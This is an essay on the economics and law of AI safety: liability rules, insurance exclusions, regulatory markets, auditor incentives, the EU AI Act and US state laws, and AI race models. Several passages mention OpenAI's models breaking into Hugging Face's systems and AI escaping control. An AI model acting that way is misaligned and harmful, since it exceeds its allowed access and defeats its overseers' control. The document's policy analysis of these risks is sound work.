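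Suppose the chatbot's developer has assets of 15. Under strict liability, if nobody takes care, it expects to lose 10% of 15, or 1.5. Care costs 2, so the developer skips it, and would do so even if care removed the risk entirely. The user can now recover only 15 of the 100, so the user again has a reason to be careful. The total cost is 6, the same as with no liability.

The problem is milder under negligence, because taking care removes the developer's whole liability, while under strict liability it only halves the chance of being liable. If the user is careful, a developer needs assets of more than 40 for care to be worth its cost under negligence, but more than 80 under strict liability. For a start-up with little money, neither rule may be enough to make care worthwhile.

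Insurance could help, but such a company has little reason to buy it. If the user is careful and the developer is careless, the chance of harm is 5%, so full cover would cost at least 5. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose only 0.75. Most of the premium would pay for losses that the developer would otherwise leave to its victims.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can, spending 2 on care cuts the developer's premium from 5 to 2.5, so it takes care. If they can't, the premium is the same either way, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Compulsory insurance can also exclude small companies that can't afford the premium,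 including some whose products would do more good than harm.

### Charging for disasters in advance

No insurer could cover the worst harms that people fear from AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. The threat of a lawsuit after such a catastrophe would not deter a company, because victims could not collect damages or would not survive to sue. Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for that risk before a disaster happens.

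In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two gaps in American law. Victims generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only in limited circumstances. Under Weil's framework, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it before a talk, developers would be strictly liable, carry more insurance as their models gained dangerous capabilities, and pay punitive damages that reflect uninsurable risks.

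Strict liability already applies to some activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI the same way.

The most unusual part is the punitive damages, which a court could impose after a smaller accident to charge the developer for risking a disaster it could never pay for. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm, and a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. Since the accident happens only once in a hundred releases, the punitive damages would have to be $10 billion, a thousand times the harm the accident did, for the developer's average payment to equal $100 million.

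The main practical difficulty is that a court would have to choose between experts' estimates of the chance of an event that has never happened. If another expert put the chance of disaster at one in a million, the damages would fall to $100 million. Damages of $10 billion would bankrupt many developers, so the proposal depends on its insurance requirement. The 1993 study of manufacturers also found that very high liability is associated with less innovation.

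Another objection, which Weil accepts in a discussion of the proposal, is that liability could give companies a strong reason to prevent small accidents, or "warning shots", while doing little about the risk of catastrophe. The reply is that damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. A wrong drug dose would then lead to little or no punitive damages, but the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems might lead to large ones, because the measures that prevent such an escape could also prevent a worse escape. This is a good answer in principle, but the court would have to estimate yet another quantity.

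Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a stopgap until governments regulate frontier AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability deals directly with the central problem. The disagreement is partly about who knows most. A regulator has to decide which precautions are worthwhile, whereas a liable developer can use its own knowledge to choose them. But Shavell's analysis favours regulation when potential harm far exceeds a company's assets, which is the case that worries Weil. Weil reports that most critics instead doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that legislators would ever adopt the plan.

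### Insurers are writing AI out

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and in 2026 many were withdrawing cover for AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through two common kinds of American policy: general liability, which covers injuries to other people, and errors and omissions, which covers mistakes in professional work. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. There was no admitted product, meaning one sold by a state-licensed insurer, to replace the lost cover. In April, Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026) gave a similar warning to Australian insurers' customers.

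Most insurance policies still don't mention AI, according to a think-tank report described by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, which leaves room for dispute. If a hospital's chatbot misses an emergency, one insurer may call it a professional mistake while another calls it a software failure, and each may expect the other to pay. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new AI exclusions too, now that AI drafts marketing material and screens job applicants. If AI wrote the instructions for a ladder and a customer fell off it, the manufacturer and its insurer might disagree about whether the injury arose from AI.

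One problem is that insurers don't know what to charge. In 2025, Erin Kenneally warned that insurers could repeat with AI the mistakes they had made with ransomware. Kenneally now says they are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, notes that Kenneally's new company, DLTASKOP, aims to give insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk. This gives Kenneally a commercial interest in the problem, but trade reporters describe the same trend.

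Hinton also reports that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that figure is roughly right, it weakens the case for compulsory insurance. An insurer can easily check whether a company uses these controls and lower its premium if it does, but this would reward precautions that rarely prevent AI accidents. The insurer would be close to Shavell's second case, in which it cannot observe the precautions that matter.

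An exclusion affects different companies differently. A large hospital group that loses its cover has more reason to demand a safe model, because it will pay for accidents itself. A small specialist may be unable to pay, which leaves its victims without compensation and weakens its reason to be careful. The worst case is a company that wrongly believes it has cover, because it behaves as though an insurer will pay when none will. Lucas and Kenneally both say most companies have not noticed the change, so this case may be common.

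### Private regulators that compete for clients

If insurers can't tell which companies are careful, somebody else could inspect them. Governments often lack the staff and technical knowledge to do so. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest using private regulators instead. Their proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), gives each party a separate job:

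- The government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators and checks that they achieve those results.
- Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profit organisations, develop ways of achieving the results and sell their services.
- AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.

For example, a government might require medical chatbots to recognise 95 of every 100 emergencies. One private regulator might have doctors test each product over three months. Another might develop software that monitors every conversation, and charge half as much. Chatbot companies would prefer the second, so both regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and faster methods. They could compete on price and convenience, but both would have to meet the government's goal.

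A later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), adds that private regulators could adapt their services to countries with different requirements without worldwide coordination. It notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies. It also concedes that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI models under state oversight and that certified developers get a legal defence in some injury lawsuits. This defence would make developers eager to be certified, but it would also make lenient certifiers more attractive to them, because a certificate would protect careless developers as well as careful ones.

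The danger is that AI companies will look for the regulator most likely to pass them. Suppose a private regulator has ten clients and earns $100,000 a year from each. One client's chatbot fails the test, and the client will leave unless it gets a pass. A false pass saves the regulator $100,000. If the government would respond by withdrawing the regulator's licence for a year, the regulator would lose $1 million, so honesty is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If a reputation for leniency would also attract new clients, the chance has to be higher still. The proposal therefore relies on a government that can check the private regulators' work, even though it may have turned to them because it could not do that work itself.

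### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be and how much a different payment system can help. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they choose and pay. The rules limited how long an auditor could work for the same factory and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certificates. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed.

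Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the standard for particles in the air, but when independent engineers remeasured, 59% were over the limit. In 73% of the audits, the reported figure was only slightly below the legal limit, which made the factory look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

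Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
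4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors became much more honest. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new system. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% when the engineers measured.

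The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories account for part of this estimate, which drops to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

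The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, if a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor despite the re-checks.

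The lesson for AI is that a regulatory market should probably not let developers choose and pay their own inspectors. Rechecking inspectors' work need not cost much. At Wilson's price of $235,000 for a set of safety tests, repeating one set in five would add an average of $47,000 per model. But AI may lack two conditions that were present in Gujarat, a way to check the truth and a regulator that acts on what it learns. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later, but two competent AI testers may disagree about what to measure. And in the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10% of the factories. Without the threat of such penalties, honest reports would have changed much less.

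### An auction that rewards more than the minimum

Even an honest inspector gives a company no reason to exceed the legal minimum. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding a prize for the safer companies. Their design works like this:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety score, a deadline and a prize, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
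2. Each company decides whether to take part and how much to spend on safety. It can't recover this money if it loses, which makes the contest an "all-pay auction".
3. The regulator tests the models and rejects any below the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random and compares their scores.
5. Both companies in a pair may release their models, but only the one with the higher score wins the prize.

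With a minimum alone, every company that takes part spends just enough to pass. In the auction, a company that values the prize at *v* spends

*b* = *p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p* is the cost of reaching the minimum and *F*(*v*) is the share of companies that value the prize at *v* or less. Suppose the minimum costs $30 million and companies value the prize at anything from nothing to $50 million, spread evenly. A company that values it at $40 million will beat 80% of its rivals, so its expected winnings are $32 million. The formula tells it to spend $46 million, which is $16 million more than the minimum requires. A company that values the prize at $10 million spends only $1 million extra.

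Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the auction raises spending on safety by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15%, compared with a minimum alone. They based these figures on assumed distributions of what companies value, not on a trial with real companies. In practice, much would depend on the prize. A tax credit of $10,000, one of the paper's examples, would be too small to influence a leading developer, but a few weeks' head start over a rival could be worth a great deal. Random pairing can also be unfair, since the two safest models might face each other. The paper suggests repeating the pairing many times or dividing the prize according to rank.

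The design relies on strong assumptions. The regulator's test must reduce safety to a single score and rank every model correctly. Companies and the regulator must test on the same kind of data, so that a company can predict its score. Higher scores must also always cost more. To support the last assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained an image classifier on increasingly balanced sets of faces. As the share of faces from the minority group rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence for one kind of fairness, but little evidence about whether spending more makes a medical chatbot less likely to miss a stroke.

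The paper does not settle how a regulator should stop companies from evading the test, but it suggests audits and the threat of legal action. The auction makes this problem more pressing because it pays companies to raise their scores. If training a chatbot to recognise invented emergencies raised its score without making it better at handling real ones, companies would spend some of the extra $16 million on that training.

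## Whom do today's AI laws bind?

Most of the main AI laws require companies to assess risks, publish safety plans and report accidents. None sets a test score that a model or product must reach. As of December 2026, the laws in force mainly bind developers. Legislators have postponed or repealed the most demanding duties on specialists, although specialists are closer to the patients and customers whom a product may harm.

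| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction and accident reports | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Specialists and the organisations that use their products | Risk management, suitable data, checks before sale | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
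| California's SB 53 | Mainly large developers | A published safety framework, accident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Companies that make or use automated tools for important decisions about people | Notices and explanations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |

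The AI Act has its own terms for the roles in the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model is the model's "provider", and a specialist that sells a medical chatbot is usually the "provider" of an AI system. A hospital that uses the chatbot is a "deployer".

### What developers must do

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documents for regulators, tell specialists what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

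Models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Otherwise, a developer could escape the stricter rules by training an equally good model with less computing power.

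These duties apply wherever the developer is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The GDPR works the same way.

The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, order corrections and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year, 3% would be $1.95 billion. In the earlier example, each week of delay to a new model postponed about $62 million in sales, so the largest fine would equal the sales postponed by about 31 weeks of delay. If the developer saw a one-in-ten chance of that fine, the expected fine would equal about three weeks of postponed sales.

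The American state laws cover fewer companies. California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Longterm Wiki), ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes it as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A medical chatbot that overlooks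 strokes falls outside this definition, no matter how many patients it harms.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue, according to the National Law Review. For a developer of Anthropic's size, $1 million is worth less than three hours of delay in the same example. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which hardly changes the comparison.

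The state laws let each developer decide what to promise in its framework. A company that promises more has more ways to break the law, so the laws could encourage modest promises. But published frameworks let customers, investors and employees compare companies, and staff who report violations have legal protection.

In the two-company game, both companies would publish frameworks that let them rush, unless customers would leave a company that rushed while the other was careful. If customers would leave, a framework that bound company A would be enough to make company B careful too. A $1 million penalty is probably too small to bind A unless breaking the framework would also hurt A's reputation.

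Illinois tries to make the promises more credible by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), it was removed from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

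An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer must hire the auditor. This resembles the old system in Gujarat. Illinois could reduce the risk of false reports by having someone else repeat part of each audit, as the experiment there did.

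### When does a specialist become a developer?

A company that modifies someone else's model can become its developer under EU law. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 10²⁵ calculations, the modification would have to take more than 3.3 × 10²⁴. A specialist company that used 10²² calculations to train the model further on medical records would be using less than 1/300 of that amount.

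Specialists often do not know how much computing power the developer used. Freshfields explains that if they cannot estimate it either, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

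So nearly all specialists can adapt a model without taking on a developer's duties. This keeps their costs down, but the test measures the size of a change rather than its effect on safety. A specialist could weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and still be far below the limit.

### Duties that specialists do not yet face

The AI Act's strictest rules for specialists apply to high-risk systems. Some are meant for uses the Act lists, such as hiring. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law. A medical chatbot can fall into the second group if it legally counts as a medical device.

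Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but left the developers' duties in place. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. National regulators were certainly delayed. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports for the Chinese news outlet Yicai that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as its point of contact, although the deadline had passed in August 2025.

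The Omnibus also affects when companies will want to release products. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a medical chatbot in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, while a rival that launches in September could not. The exemption also discourages improvement. If compliance would cost €300,000 and a safer design would bring in only €200,000, the company would do better to keep the old design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

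Other parts of the Omnibus deal with the gap between what developers and specialists know. If a specialist buys a model and builds it into a high-risk product, the two companies must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the developer will provide. If the specialist takes a finished AI system and turns it into a high-risk one, the original supplier must share its technical documents, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. The Omnibus made breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

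But a supplier can avoid the duty to help with a converted system by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably add such a sentence to their terms, since doing so takes almost no effort. These duties are also in the part of the Act that has been postponed. Until that part applies, a specialist has to rely on the general documents that developers must already give their customers.

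Specialists do face some EU rules now. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such material, or if it foreseeably can and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. This rule is much closer to a safety floor than the duty to publish a framework, and it gives both companies and users a reason to act properly.

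Colorado has retreated further than the EU. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take steps against discrimination by high-risk systems, but the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to take effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law applies only to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. An employer that rejects someone using such a tool will have 30 days to explain the tool's role, as CFO Dive reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, delays it.

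A duty to explain rejections gives employers a reason to choose tools whose results they can explain, but only a weak reason to choose accurate ones. Another provision may have more effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that developers and the companies that use their tools cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims to each other by contract. A powerful developer therefore cannot make a small customer carry all the legal risk, though it can charge more to cover its own share.

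### Should a government be able to stop a release?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that publishing safety plans was no longer enough. He had earlier favoured disclosure because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless requirements and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets for aircraft safety.

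Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. It could do so only on the grounds of these four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects, as in the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

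A fixed fine of $1 million matters less as a developer grows. The power to block a release avoids this problem, because a blocked release costs the developer more when the model is more valuable. Developers would therefore have good reason to find dangerous flaws before an outside tester did. But a regulator's delays and mistakes would also be expensive, which is Sacks's objection. The plan also leaves out ordinary harms. A model could pass all four tests and still give poor medical advice, so hospitals and patients would need other protection.

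When the essay appeared, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the essay went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing giving the government a similar power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on their draft. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could appeal to a federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the tests.

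Other proposals would rely more on audits and fines. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to manage and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that the bill's penalties would reach $250,000 per violation per day. That is less than 3% of the sales that a day's delay would postpone in the earlier example, so a leading developer might simply pay the fine. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

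The dispute over federal law is also about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Senate draft would override state AI laws too. Developers would benefit from one set of rules. House Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's view that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

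If Congress stopped states from regulating development but not use, new state rules would fall mainly on specialists and their customers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone is the arrangement that can backfire. A federal duty on developers could prevent this if it kept them at least as careful as they would otherwise be, but pre-emption with a weak federal duty would be riskier.

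A single federal standard is less obviously needed than when each state was drafting its own rules, because the three state laws on developers are very similar. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer is unlikely to write a different safety framework for the other 47 states.

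### What companies and regulators have done

Companies' clearest response so far has been to publish documents. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, but several had already done so voluntarily, so not all of the frameworks can be attributed to the law. The law also hasn't stopped companies from weakening their promises. In February, a month after it took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and SB 53 did not forbid this.

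Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice that the Commission has approved, or by showing in another way that they meet the Act's requirements. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Signatures show that a company accepts a procedure, but not whether its products have become safer.

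Some evidence suggests that companies withhold products because of European law, but the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer its new models for text and images in the EU, mainly because of uncertainty over using Europeans' personal data for training. Apple delayed several AI features there the same year and blamed the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms. Neither case shows how the AI Act's safety duties affect releases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not comment when journalists asked in September 2026 which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

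The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. In September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Up to early December, the Commission's publicly reported enforcement against developers was limited to such requests and warnings.

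The EU may not have enough staff to do more. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With more than 30 companies to question, that is about one person per company. A duty to report accidents also does little good if the regulator has to read about them online. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

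The Commission has opened a confidential channel for specialists to report developers that break the rules. This is sensible, because a specialist may notice a flaw in a model before any regulator does. But a specialist that depends on one developer may be afraid to report that developer, even in confidence.

### Why these laws do not yet test backfiring

To test Laufer and colleagues' prediction, researchers would need a law that sets a weak minimum standard only for specialists, and measurements of the developer's model and the specialist's product before and after the law takes effect. The evidence so far covers only signatures, frameworks and letters from regulators.

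The laws in force do not fit the prediction well. SB 53 binds developers rather than specialists. The EU's high-risk rules might have tested the prediction, but they do not apply yet. Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it took effect. Companies may still have changed their plans because of the act in the two years before the repeal, so that period would be a poor baseline.

Researchers would also struggle to find companies for comparison, because developers usually sell the same model in many countries, and a rule in Europe can change the product that Americans use. The laws arrived while models were improving quickly and after serious accidents, including the one at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's models became safer in late 2026, the cause might be the AI Act, the accident or better training methods.

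Once the high-risk rules begin, European law will bind both developers and specialists, but their duties may cover different kinds of safety. The stricter duties on developers target large-scale risks, while a company specializing in medical AI will have to worry about wrong diagnoses. A developer could meet its duties and still do less work on medical accuracy because it expected specialists to do more. So the law could still backfire in principle, even though it binds both companies.

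The Omnibus may have accidentally created a partial test of whether developers cut back when their customers come under a duty. Specialists in hiring will face the new rules from December 2027, while makers of AI medical devices will have until August 2028. If developers do cut back, their models should become less reliable at hiring tasks than at medical ones during those eight months. Researchers could give the same test cases to the developer's model and to the specialists' products before and after each date. They might reuse the 60 medical cases from the study of ChatGPT Health, provided developers had not trained their models on them. A difference between the two fields would be useful evidence, but finding none would not disprove the prediction, because eight months is a short time and developers have known both dates since July 2026.

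## Does more competition among developers make AI less safe?

Today's laws mostly let developers decide how fast to build their next models, so a developer's caution may depend on how many rivals it has. Economists expect competition to benefit customers in most industries. But in economic models of a frontier race, where developers compete to be first to build the most capable AI systems, competition usually makes developers less careful. Results differ on whether adding more rivals makes the race more dangerous, mostly because the models use different assumptions about where the danger comes from.

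### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. Only the winner builds its AI, which works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

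A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut does damage only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

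*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, and with μ and *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, which would add 0.005 to its expected payoff, but the greater risk of disaster would subtract 0.005. With five teams, that greater risk would subtract only 0.002, because each team expects to win one time in five. Safety therefore falls to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

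The table below gives the chance of a disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ still at 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, so an arrangement that gave the losers part of the winner's profit would make the race safer. In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because that knowledge gives a weak team a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to drop precautions.

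Later research is more favorable to openness about capabilities. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise risk by making closely matched teams compete harder, but can also lower it because a team that learns it is far behind may give up. According to Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, a race in which everyone's capability is public is less risky than one in which each team knows only its own, unless even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

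More teams can also lower the risk. When capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In a model where enmity (how much a team minds a rival winning) is 0.5 and μ (the importance of capability relative to precautions) is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

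How well any of this fits AI depends on how much a developer gains by skipping precautions. If full testing takes one month and the leading developers are six months apart, skipping the tests will rarely change who is ahead, but it could if they are only two weeks apart. Askell and colleagues also point to the assumption that money spent on responsible development speeds a company up less than money spent in other ways. That assumption is weaker where safety research also makes a model more reliable and so more useful.

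### Does a third rival make it worse?

In that first model, the only drawback of precautions is that a team may fall behind in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. A firm with no rivals gains from speed only because AGI arrives sooner. A firm with rivals also gains by arriving before them, so it moves resources from safety to speed. If the industry's total resources stay fixed but more firms share them, a larger portion goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

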